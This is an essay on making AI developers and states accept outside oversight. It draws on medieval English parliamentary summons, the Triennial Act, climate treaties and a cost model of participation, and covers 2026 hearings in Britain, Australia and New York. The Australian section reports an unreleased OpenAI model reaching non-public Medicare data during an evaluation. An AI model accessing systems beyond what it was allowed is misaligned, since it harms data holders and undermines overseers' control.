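# How powerful AI developers and states can be made to take part in shared oversight

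## What it takes to bind a powerful party to oversight

Oversight of AI developers means that people outside a company examine how it builds, tests and releases its systems. Legislatures, regulators, government institutes and private auditors all do some of this work. They mainly examine frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence.

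Overseers question executives, read internal documents, test models and audit the whole organisation. Audits are the most thorough of these methods. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from lower levels where the auditor relies on what the company chooses to disclose to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Developers that share non-public information with outsiders usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they keep substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

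Oversight depends on the company taking part, since better tests do not help an overseer who has no model to test. The parties that most need oversight are also the most able to refuse it, because they have money, lawyers and other places to do business, and because the overseer often needs something from them.

The other powerful parties are states, especially those that host frontier developers. A host state has legal power over a company on its soil but may hesitate to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments regulate companies on which they also depend for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. SpaceX is a large example. *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* (TVN24) puts its market value above $2 trillion and, citing CNBC, lists the Pentagon among the users of its Grok models. Others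 may also want to oversee the host state itself, and foreign inspectors can hardly enter a laboratory without its consent. Rivalry makes both developers and states reluctant to accept oversight. *Who Can Say No?* observes that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others, and that the same holds among countries. Oversight that takes time or exposes secrets raises the same worry about going first.

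Climate negotiators have faced this difficulty for longer. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an effective treaty must get countries to join and comply while requiring them to change their behaviour substantially. Almost every country joined the UN climate convention and all of them complied with it, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some countries to cut theirs. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but in 2005 was emitting about 30 per cent more than its target. High participation is therefore weak evidence of oversight until one knows what the participants have agreed to do.

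### Four levels of participation

**Attending** means sending a representative. SpaceXAI did not attend a New York City Council hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026, but sent a policy manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, to a second hearing on 16 October.

**Answering** means replying to the question asked. In October 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons questioned four developers. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not refused enough requests and its alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A witness can also attend without answering. In New York, Council Speaker Julie Menin got Grok to produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Castillo Madrid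 said the safety team could look into the incident but did not directly address the images.

**Giving access** means letting the overseer see or test what the company would not otherwise show. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release, but only those that companies choose to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) describes.

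**Acting on the findings** means changing course because of what the overseer found. At the British hearing, Anthropic's representative promised that the company would withdraw a model if a British agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, and Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt the training or deployment of a model under its control. Both added, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, that other firms host some of their models and that the developer cannot always switch those off. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, conceded that he cannot block a release, so the company would also decide what evidence is convincing. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra does not count as acting on an overseer's findings, since the company was acting on its own tests.

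Participation becomes more burdensome at each level. Attending takes a day of somebody's time, while giving access to systems can expose trade secrets and acting on a finding can delay a product worth billions. A company may therefore attend and answer questions for years without giving access to its systems.

### Invitation, summons, duty, condition

Overseers have several legal forms for bringing a party in, and they differ in what absence costs.

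Refusing an invitation carries no legal penalty, so the invited party decides whether to attend. On 22 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Business Committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, with possible questions that included whether the law should require safety testing before release (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). All four attended. In the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to attend an Australian Senate hearing (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026).

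A subpoena is an order to appear that carries a legal penalty for absence. The New York City Council served one on SpaceXAI and could ask the state's Supreme Court to enforce it. Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* reports that the other four companies confirmed their attendance after Menin threatened to subpoena them too. An invitation is therefore more effective when the body sending it has subpoena power.

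A standing duty applies even when the overseer has not asked for anything. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents would be one, and Duff Gordon put it first among the things a law on AI should require. With such a duty, the overseer does not have to know in advance what to ask, but there still has to be a penalty for breaching it.

A market-access condition lets a party sell or raise money in a market only if it accepts oversight. A party that refuses loses access automatically, so the overseer does not have to pursue it. Such a condition can influence a foreign company that the overseer could not summon, provided the company wants access to the market. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, applies the idea to states by banning trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting substances and in products that contain them.

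### A model of the decision to take part

A party that faces an overseer can take part, refuse while staying within the overseer's reach, or leave. Each course has a price. Taking part costs C (staff time, exposed secrets, delays), minus any benefit B that only participants receive. Refusal brings a penalty of size S with probability p, so its expected cost is p·S. Exit, which means leaving the overseer's reach by withdrawing from a treaty, a market or a jurisdiction, costs X. The party takes part only if that is no dearer than the cheaper of the two alternatives:

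C − B ≤ min(p·S, X)

Let C = 100, B = 20, p = 0.5 and S = 300. Taking part then leaves the party worse off by C − B = 80, while refusing leaves it worse off by an expected pS = 150. It therefore takes part if it cannot leave, but leaves if doing so would set it back only 60. The table varies one or two numbers at a time.

| Situation | C − B | p·S | X | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit impossible | 80 | 150 | none | take part |
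| Exit costs 60 | 80 | 150 | 60 | leave |
| Exit costs 60, penalty ten times larger | 80 | 1,500 | 60 | leave |
| Exit costs 60, benefit raised to 50 | 50 | 150 | 60 | take part |
| Exit impossible, p falls to 0.2 | 80 | 60 | none | stay and refuse |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. They show that a heavier fine does not work on a party that can leave at little cost. The overseer has to raise the cost of leaving, lower the cost of taking part, or reserve more of the benefits for participants. A market-access condition can be counted as a larger B, because only participants can make the sales, or as a larger X, because a party that leaves loses them. Including it in both would count the same sales twice.

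The term p·S comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) starts from the point that no society can take obedience to law for granted. Following Becker, Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) says that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, to a first approximation, as much as a certain loss of $100. Stigler argues that a state can't always save on police by raising the fine, because penalties must also rise with the offence. If a thief loses his hand over five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, an oversight regime that punished one evasive answer as severely as total absence would give an evasive witness a reason not to appear.

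*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which a firm's compliance with Indian data-protection law depends on the probability that a breach is detected and sanctioned. Compliance costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). A breach that the regulator detects and sanctions costs 250 crore in penalties and 100 crore in lost reputation. At a joint probability of 15 per cent, non-compliance has an expected cost of 52.5 crore, so the firm complies, and it would do so at any probability above about 3 per cent. With a penalty that large, the weak point is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches. The example also assumes that the firm cannot leave the jurisdiction, which is optimistic for a company that could serve its customers from elsewhere. Detection matters more at some levels of participation than at others, because anyone can see when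 a party is absent, but an evaluator may not know whether the model being tested is the one the company uses.

The benefit B should also include only what the overseer can withhold, because much of what oversight achieves is open to everybody. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* points out that no country can be excluded from the gains of a cooler climate and that cutting emissions is costly, so countries need penalties or rewards to join. A developer that avoids audits would likewise enjoy some of the public trust that its rivals' audits create.

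### When a threat is credible

So far p has been a fixed number, but it depends on the overseer's enforcement capacity, meaning its legal power, practical ability and willingness to penalize a party that refuses. Willingness is the hardest of these to judge from outside. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would harm the enforcer less than letting the refusal stand.

Barrett compares threats that met this test with threats that failed it. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs, to take effect in December 2003, on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, so Europe never had to carry out its threat. The United States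 never considered leaving the WTO, whose members enjoy low trade barriers that they can deny to outsiders.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. But it could bargain for a generous limit in that period before agreeing to join, so in effect it decided whether to punish itself. Other members could suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but if the offender was a large seller, permit prices would rise and the buyers who had voted for the suspension would pay more.

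Severity makes this worse. Barrett notes that punishments typically lose credibility as they grow, so p tends to fall as S rises. Suppose the overseer in the example doubles the penalty from 300 to 600, and the party, doubting that anyone would impose it, now puts the probability at 0.1. The expected penalty drops from 150 to 60, and the party now does better by refusing.

A government that relies on a developer's models would share the harm from banning them. Going to court over a subpoena carries much less risk, and the New York City Council would have lost a good deal of authority if it had backed down in front of four companies that had shown up. According to Menin's account in TVN24, SpaceX agreed to testify two days after the Council announced that it would go to court. This is decent evidence that a small, believable threat can get a company to attend a hearing, but it is little evidence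 that such a threat can secure access, because the company would have had far more to lose by granting it.

### What the model leaves out

The condition has no separate term for reputational damage. The Indian example adds this damage to the fine, so it counts only if a violation is detected and sanctioned. But missing a public hearing can damage a company's reputation immediately, whether or not a penalty follows. If that damage came to 30, the party in the last row of the table would lose 90 by refusing, which would be enough to make it attend.

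The model also leaves out domestic politics, because it treats a state as a single decision-maker. Florida's citrus growers mattered to the steel dispute because of an election, not because of their share of the American economy. The model assumes that parties calculate their interests, so it leaves out habit too, though officials may keep attending a body mainly because their predecessors did. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how AI providers decide whether to enter a regulated market, makes the same assumption. Its guarantees work through incentives rather than physical restrictions, and the paper acknowledges that they assume rational providers.

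There may be no higher authority to impose S on states, which is why they look for self-enforcing agreements that each party prefers to keep without being compelled. Barrett warns that the prospect of penalties may also lead parties to weaken an agreement until they run no risk of incurring them. In the model, this lowers C, and everyone takes part because the agreement no longer requires much of them.

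The same questions therefore apply to any institution that has tried to hold a powerful party, whether a baron, a company or a nuclear power. What obliged the party to attend? What did it lose by refusing, and who bore the burden of imposing that loss? Could it leave, and what would it lose by leaving? Once there, how much oversight did it accept? It might only attend, or it might also answer questions, give access and act on what the overseer found.

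## The English Parliament: nobles compelled to attend

Parliaments spread across western Europe between 1200 and 1500. Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker measured how active these assemblies were and found that they later lost influence in southern and central Europe but gained it in Britain and the Netherlands. The English Parliament has met since the thirteenth century, with one long interruption when Charles I governed without it for the eleven years before 1640.

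Many social scientists think the English Parliament became regular and inclusive because kings were weak, needed money for their wars and had to grant rights in return. Deborah Boucoyannis, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Kings as Judges* (2021) that it did so because the crown was strong enough to make its most powerful subjects attend. She writes about medieval states and draws modern lessons only for developing countries, so any lesson for the oversight of AI developers is an inference from her work.

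### From compulsory attendance to limits on the king

Every landholder in England ultimately held his land from the king and owed him service for it, including attendance at his court. Boucoyannis explains in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015) that from the eleventh century, a noble who failed to appear there marked himself as a rebel. Once Parliament existed, a noble who missed it without a written royal excuse faced a penalty, and his absence could delay proceedings and lead to an enquiry. The king chose which nobles to call and sent each a personal writ of summons, a written order to appear. Until the seventeenth century, no noble had a right to attend.

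To hold regular meetings, a king needed regular business as well as the power to compel attendance. Kings mostly asked for taxes to fight wars, which came irregularly, but subjects petitioned the king all the time about land disputes and complaints against officials. Parliament was a court as well as a council (the House of Lords kept its judicial role until 2009), and the king obliged nobles to help hear these petitions. When he needed a tax, the people whose agreement he needed were already meeting. In *Medieval Institutions*, Boucoyannis calls this combination of justice and taxation "functional layering and institutional fusion". By the same reasoning, a legislature that calls AI executives only after a scandal has no regular business to keep them coming.

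Nobles also had their own reasons to attend. Royal courts decided who held and inherited land, and nobles who could not escape taxation had a reason to be present when the king set taxes. Nobles on the Continent who paid no tax did not have that reason.

Regular attendance then helped nobles overcome a collective action problem. A noble who resisted the king alone risked his estates, while one who waited for others to resist could share the gains without the risk. Nobles who met regularly could find out who else objected and resist as a group. In *Explaining Functional Layering and Institutional Fusion* (2021), a chapter of the book, Boucoyannis uses this to explain how a strong king became a limited one. By the early 1300s the nobles were effectively taking over an institution that the king had forced them to join.

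English nobles could resist the king without regular meetings of Parliament. Barons acted together to force concessions from King John in 1215, before Parliament existed, and barons revolted against Henry III in 1258, before it met regularly. Regular meetings probably made resistance easier, though, because nobles could object in session without first raising an army.

A king who could compel the nobles could also reach the people under their jurisdiction. The Commons, who represented the counties and towns, began attending gradually. They attended 6 of 50 parliaments between 1258 and 1286, 13 of 34 between 1290 and 1310, 17 of 19 between 1311 and 1327, and every one after that.

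Land also made exit difficult, because a baron who fled abroad had to leave his estates behind. The University of Oxford's *Power over the most Powerful*, also by Boucoyannis, gives an example of the stronger threat available to owners of movable wealth. In 1568 the Ottoman sultan Selim II moved to dispossess the monks of Mount Athos. They threatened to sell up and scatter around the world, which would have cost him their taxes, and he relented. Henry VIII of England went through with a far larger seizure of monastic land, and Parliament approved it. The inference from medieval England to AI is weakest on exit, because an AI developer falls somewhere between a baron and the monks. Its data centres are hard to move, but its staff, trained models and legal seat are easier to move.

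### How strong the crown was, and how many came

To measure royal power over the nobility, Boucoyannis used the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* to compile a dataset of 317 nobles from between 1200 and 1350. The crown confiscated land from at least 44 per cent of them, or about 140 people, for breaching their feudal obligations. Kings could evidently punish the most powerful people in the country, and often did. The figure is weaker evidence about attendance at Parliament, because a noble could breach his obligations by rebelling as well as by staying away. The dictionary may also over-represent nobles who quarrelled with the king, because it may favour people with eventful lives.

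According to a second dataset, England could raise three times as many troops per head as France before 1400. Boucoyannis's estimates of English taxation per head are two to three times the French level in one account and three to four times in another.

She also sorted the meetings of the English Parliament and the French Estates-General by their business. Before 1350, at most a third of the meetings were about tax. The share was only 15 per cent in the two decades before 1295, when Edward I summoned the "Model Parliament", whose form later parliaments kept. This is good evidence that taxation was not why Parliament met regularly. It doesn't settle how much taxation mattered, since a king might have tolerated many sessions of petitions to get the few that brought in money.

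Historians of England complain that no more than a third of the nobles whom kings summoned to Parliament attended. Boucoyannis answers that this was still more people than French records suggest for France, which had three times the population, though she concedes that those records are extremely scant. The comparison supports her claim that England was ahead, but the English figure also means that about two-thirds of the nobles summoned by the strongest king in Europe stayed away.

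Absences could stop Parliament from doing business. When it opened in November 1381, so many lords and prelates were missing that Richard II adjourned it to the next day, according to the roll in British History Online's *November 1381*. The next day, many of the knights and townsmen failed to answer to their names, and he adjourned it again.

Within months, *The Act 5 Ric. 2 Stat. 2 1382* ordered everyone who received a summons to attend, from archbishops and dukes to the burgesses of a borough. Anyone who stayed away without a reasonable and honest excuse would "be amerced, and otherwise punished", as was the old custom. An amercement was a money penalty set at the court's discretion. The statute confirmed an old duty but fixed no sum, so the penalty was no more predictable than before. The clause is still part of the law of England and Wales.

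Some people sought exemption from the duty. In February 1365 the prior of Lewes, the head of a monastery, won permanent exemption by showing that kings had summoned his predecessors only occasionally, according to British History Online's *Edward III*. Others attended but left early. Parliament often settled its most important matters at the end of a session, and the *Attendance in Parliament Act 1514*, reproduced by vLex, forbade members of the Commons to leave before then.

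These records suggest that a noble who defied the king could lose his land, while one who merely missed a session risked an uncertain fine or nothing. The threat of losing land probably kept nobles from refusing the king's authority outright, but the weaker penalty for missing sessions left a good deal of absence.

### France and Castile

The Paris Parlement began much like the English Parliament. Both grew out of a royal council and heard petitions. But French kings, whose great lords typically defied their orders, staffed the Parlement with paid officials. It remained a law court until the Revolution and worked well as one, but the nobles were not in it. When the king wanted a tax, he had to call a separate body, the Estates-General, which had no judicial work that required it to meet regularly. It did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

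France held more consultations than England up to 1350, counting the king's separate meetings with nobles or towns. French assemblies also drove harder bargains. Some claimed the right to judge whether a war was necessary, and some obtained refunds when a threatened war didn't come. In 1355, with an attack imminent, the Estates agreed to pay for defence if they could share in government, meet regularly, control the collection and spending of the tax, and make nobles pay more than rich commoners. The agreement failed because the nobles, the strongest party to it, did not comply and the king could not force them to.

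In Castile the crown could bind only the towns. Nobles and the Church mostly escaped royal justice, so when the Cortes, the Castilian parliament, met to deal with justice, it handled only urban business. The Cortes developed early and was large, and in 1295 some 130 towns of Castile and León sent about two representatives each. It continued to meet after the Estates-General had lapsed, but most of the population had no voice in it, nobles paid no tax, and the towns could not effectively resist the crown on their own. An assembly can therefore be well attended for a long time even though the parties that most need to be there are missing.

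### Delegates who could bind their communities

Nobles spoke for themselves in Parliament, but counties and towns had to send representatives. From the 1290s the king's writs routinely required these representatives to bring full powers (*plena potestas*), which meant that their communities accepted in advance whatever they agreed to. The practice came from Roman law, where a client gave such powers to the agent who represented him in court. According to the writs of 1295, the king did not want business to remain unfinished "for defect of this power".

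French kings asked for the same thing but often failed to get it. When they were collecting taxes for war, deputies repeatedly answered that they had no authority to choose between the options and had to consult at home. Many delegates in Castile, Hungary and Poland likewise came with instructions only to "hear and report". Such limited mandates left more power with the community, and Boucoyannis grants that they were more democratic. But they also meant that the assembly's decisions were not final, because every town could reopen them.

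A delegate without powers can attend and answer questions, but cannot commit anyone to act. The policy manager SpaceXAI sent to the New York City Council is in roughly that position.

Granting full powers to a representative was a burden on communities, which also had to pay his expenses. A knight attending Parliament could cost his community twice the daily wage for military service. Enforcing these obligations took an extensive administration. Sheriffs, who were royal officers, probably oversaw about 640 elections in county courts and borough assemblies between 1313 and 1316. Few representatives served twice in the early years. Re-election became more common from the 1310s, as Parliament gained influence over the king, and by the early 1400s so many outsiders wanted to sit for other people's boroughs that new laws were needed to stop them. It took more than a century for attendance to change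 from an obligation into a privilege.

### Bargains, child kings and the Church

Boucoyannis opposes the view that Parliament was an exchange of taxes for rights, though plenty of evidence fits that view. In the thirteenth century almost every request for a tax came with a demand that the king reconfirm Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 in which King John had accepted limits on his power. After 1237 the barons refused all ten grants that Henry III requested.

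She replies that kings gave up very little in these bargains. They broke their promises so often that by 1400 Parliament had asked for the charter to be reconfirmed forty times, yet they still collected taxes. Only two of the charter's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions omitted both. She attributes the ten refusals to the barons having already paid heavily in other ways and seeing no benefit to the kingdom in a war for Henry's family lands in France. She may well be right, but the refusals still show that the king could not always make barons pay, even when he could make them attend.

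Douglass North and Barry Weingast place the turning point much later. As Boucoyannis reports their argument, Parliament's control over government after the revolution of 1688 produced England's exceptional ability to raise revenue. She replies that Parliament had its basic form by 1295 and that English kings were already taxing more heavily than French ones in the twelfth century, so a seventeenth-century settlement cannot have created either. Her reply is convincing about Parliament's origins, but North and Weingast could still be right about what happened after 1688, and Boucoyannis herself allows that bargaining mattered once the institution existed.

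Andrej Kokkonen, Jørgen Møller and Anders Sundell found that parliaments met more often while the ruler was a child, which is harder to reconcile with her argument because a child king is about as weak as a king can be. Møller describes the mechanism in *The perennial problem of succession* (Oxford University Press, 2022). When John died in 1216, his son Henry III was nine. The regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war and a French prince who wanted the throne, and the regency made political concessions to win support, including repeated confirmations of Magna Carta.

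Boucoyannis objects that frequent meetings do not prove that a parliament is strong, since it may keep meeting because it cannot agree on anything. Boucoyannis also argues that concessions made under a child king last only if strong kings rule before and after him. Henry II had built the royal courts before Henry III took the throne in 1216, and Edward I consolidated royal power after Henry III, whereas similar moments elsewhere in Europe had no lasting effect.

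Her first objection is fair but a little awkward for her, because her own case for England relies on how regularly its Parliament met. The second is plausible but hard to test with so few countries, since almost any weak reign that left a lasting parliament will have had a strong king at some point before or after it. Kokkonen and Møller have come to agree with her in part. In *Succession, power-sharing and the development of representative institutions in medieval Europe* (2020), they argue that successions bring short-term concessions, which do not permanently alter the balance of power between ruler and elite. Both accounts can be true if weak rulers grant the concessions and strong institutions preserve them.

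Another explanation, from Møller's *The Ecclesiastical Roots of Representation and Consent*, is that kingdoms copied representation and rule by consent from the Catholic Church. Boucoyannis agrees that the Church was using delegates with full powers by the mid-thirteenth century. But the practice was available all over Europe, so it can't explain why England enforced it and France did not.

### The Triennial Act: a summons without the king

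A medieval summons worked only if the king wanted a Parliament. Statutes from the fourteenth century told him to hold one often but gave no one outside his government the authority to act if he didn't. Charles I ignored them for eleven years. In 1640, after a disastrous war against the Scots, twelve peers petitioned him to call a Parliament. A Scottish army backed the demand, and he gave in. The resulting Long Parliament passed the Triennial Act in February 1641 as its first law.

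The *Triennial Act 1640* (dated by the old calendar) required a Parliament to meet by 10 September in the third year after the last one had sat. If none did, a series of other people had to call one.

| Who had to act | What they had to do | When Parliament would meet | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper | send out the writs within six days, without waiting for the king | second Monday in November | loss of office and further punishment by Parliament |
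| Any twelve or more peers | meet at Westminster and send out the writs by the last Monday in November | third Monday in January | clerks and messengers who refused to help lost their posts |
| Sheriffs and other local officers | hold elections without writs | second Tuesday in March | £1,000 for a sheriff |
| The voters | elect members themselves if the officers did not | second Tuesday in March | £1,000 for a county, £200 for a city, £100 for a borough |

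These penalties fell on the people the king would have needed to keep a Parliament from meeting, not on the king himself. Anyone who drafted or carried out a royal order against the Act lost, among other things, the right to sue in court or leave property by will. The Lord Mayor of London could sue for the fines, and the City kept a fifth of the proceeds, so someone outside the royal government had a financial reason to enforce the law. Peers and members who did not attend were liable to the same punishment as if the king had summoned them.

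*The Baronial Context of the 1641 Triennial Act* (Scott 2025) traces the argument over who should summon Parliament if the king did not. The Commons wanted sheriffs to do it, and voters if the sheriffs failed. Charles was appalled that constables and "I know not whom" might exercise his prerogative. He proposed giving the power only to the Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper, whom he appointed and presumably expected to control. A committee of the Lords kept both the ministers and the local officers, and added twelve peers who would act after the ministers and before the local officers. Charles assented after a delegation of peers came to him prepared to make threats if necessary.

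The Act therefore passed because the king was weak then, and its effect was never clear. Cope's *The Inconveniences of Long Intermissions of Parliament and a Remedy for Them* (1981) argues that it "provided no real solution" and would not have passed if it had. Charles I never tested it, because the Long Parliament was still sitting when civil war broke out in 1642.

The Act caused trouble under his son, Charles II. One clause automatically dissolved any Parliament that the king had kept suspended past the September deadline. In March 1664 Charles told both Houses that plotters had read the Act to mean that the present Parliament had already expired and that they could elect a new one themselves. He thought their calculation absurd, but it showed a weakness of automatic rules. People can disagree about whether the condition has been met, and the Act named nobody to decide. In the same speech,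 printed in British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 11*, he said that he loved Parliaments but would "never suffer a Parliament to come together" by the means the Act prescribed.

Parliament repealed it within about two weeks. The *Triennial Parliaments Act 1664* called the old law a derogation of the crown's rights. It kept the rule that no more than three years should pass between Parliaments but removed the powers of officials, peers, sheriffs and voters to act if the king broke it. The *House of Lords Journal* for 5 April records that Charles, on giving his assent, promised that he would not be "One Hour the less without a Parliament" because of the repeal. He dissolved his last Parliament in March 1681 and had not called another when he died in February 1685, almost a year past the limit. Nobody else had the legal power to call one.

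## Legislatures that call AI executives: Australia, Britain and the United States

Legislatures can order people to appear before them, but such an order generally has no force outside the country. Most frontier developers are American, so the Australian and British parliaments often cannot compel the people they want to question. In late 2026 lawmakers in Australia, Britain and the United States questioned technology executives about AI. The US Congress had by far the strongest powers, though its most prominent hearing concerned chip exports to China rather than the safety of AI models.

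### Mark Zuckerberg stays away, 2018–2019

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the US Congress in April but turned down repeated invitations from a British House of Commons committee. That November the committee's chair, Damian Collins, brought together lawmakers from nine countries for a joint hearing in London, because Zuckerberg might find it harder to refuse them all at once. Facebook sent a policy executive, Richard Allan, instead, and the lawmakers left an empty chair for Zuckerberg behind a name card.

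The same committee did get hold of internal Facebook documents that month. The founder of Six4Three, an American software company that was suing Facebook, had access to them while visiting London. The House's serjeant at arms, the officer who enforces its orders, went to his hotel, and the founder handed over the documents under threat of punishment. Collins published about 250 pages in December. The committee could not compel Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in the same way because he stayed in California.

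Canada went further. Before the lawmakers met again in Ottawa in May 2019, a Canadian committee summoned Zuckerberg and his chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Neither came. Facebook sent two policy staff, and the committee voted for an open-ended summons that officials could serve if either executive entered Canada. The Canadian House of Commons never held either in contempt. Zuckerberg suffered some bad publicity and perhaps had a reason to avoid Canada for a while. These consequences were minor enough to suggest to other executives that they could safely ignore a foreign summons.

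### Australia: one hearing declined, another attended

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month.

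Two Australian parliamentary committees were already looking into AI. A Senate inquiry chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the companies' chief executives, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, led by the governing Labor Party, had not asked for either of them (Stan, 2026, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*).

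Both companies declined the Senate's invitation, saying it had come too late, and Anthropic asked for another date, The Straits Times reported. Their reason is believable, because the invitation had reached them only a few days before the hearing. But OpenAI was sending its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States to the joint committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, so it was questioned in public by the committee that had not asked for Altman. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026).

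The Senate had limited power to make Altman and Amodei appear. Australian committees can summon witnesses, and under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 either house can punish contempt, meaning obstruction of its work, with up to six months in prison. It can instead fine a person up to A$5,000 or a company up to A$25,000. But a summons has no legal force in California, where both men work. The Senate could have summoned local staff such as David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, but they may know little about a training run in San Francisco. A fine of A$25,000 would also matter little to either company.

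The companies had other reasons to come. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that each was waiting for clearance of a large data centre in Australia where it had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power. Both had also pressed the government to let them train AI on more Australian content. Staying away would have brought almost no penalty, but it might have endangered benefits that the government controlled. The committee was in effect relying on the government's bargaining power, and would have had much less hold over a company that wanted nothing from Australia.

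Kwon began by apologising and said OpenAI had learned to inform people early, even when it had only partial information. He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also told the committee Altman had not known about the Medicare breach when he met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, although others at OpenAI had.

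Kwon and Masters both said they would accept laws requiring AI companies to report breaches by their agents. The companies acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about a breach. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched for breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". Calling competitors on the same day gave each a reason to look more candid than the other.

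On 12 October the joint committee's chair, Jo Briskey of Labor, and its deputy chair, Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberals, wrote to Albanese with early recommendations. They called for independent safety audits, access for outside experts to company systems and prompt reporting of incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

The government announced on 10 November that it would make much of this compulsory. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, all frontier AI companies wishing to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties". The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start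 date or a threshold for deciding which companies the rules would cover.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the hearing. The government said its plan was in line with the committee's letter, but it had promised legislation on frontier models before the letter arrived. On the same day, it published the 18 recommendations of its own review of the breach and accepted all of them. One was for a "failure to prevent" offence. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, describes it as applying to a company that builds a model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. The breach probably did the most to bring about the legislation, and the committee may have influenced its contents.

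### Britain: an invitation that the press called a summons

On 22 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business Committee, sent letters inviting four companies to attend, though Koopman (2026) called this a "summons" in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*. Byrne asked each company to confirm within a week that an appropriate representative would attend, which left the choice of witness largely to the company.

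| Company | Who received the letter | Who came on 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon, policy chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Tom Duff Gordon |
| Anthropic | Pip White, head of UK and Ireland | Liam Booth-Smith, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice-president | Owen Larter, public policy |
| Meta | Derya Matras, vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Rob Sherman |

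At least three of the four witnesses worked on policy rather than on building or testing models. They could state the company's position on a law, which was much of what the committee wanted to know, but were less suited to explaining how a model had behaved in a test.

Byrne had four whistleblowers testify first so that the companies could not simply make their case. All four were former employees, and they included people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to the companies and heard from officials last. The letters had contained ten questions, and Infobae reports that one concerned the personal liability of executives who approve a model's release.

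The companies disagreed about binding rules. Booth-Smith said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon wanted some elements to be mandatory and also supported an international convention. Larter and Sherman did not give the committee a plain yes or no. Larter, asked directly whether Google DeepMind supported a compulsory legal framework, replied that its priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors.

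Byrne told *Wired* that he had wanted to expose these differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He achieved the first aim, but the second needs more evidence, because a disagreement about what the law should be does not show that any company has broken a voluntary promise. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the AI Security Institute, made the more damaging admission when she agreed that the whole British regime was voluntary for the moment.

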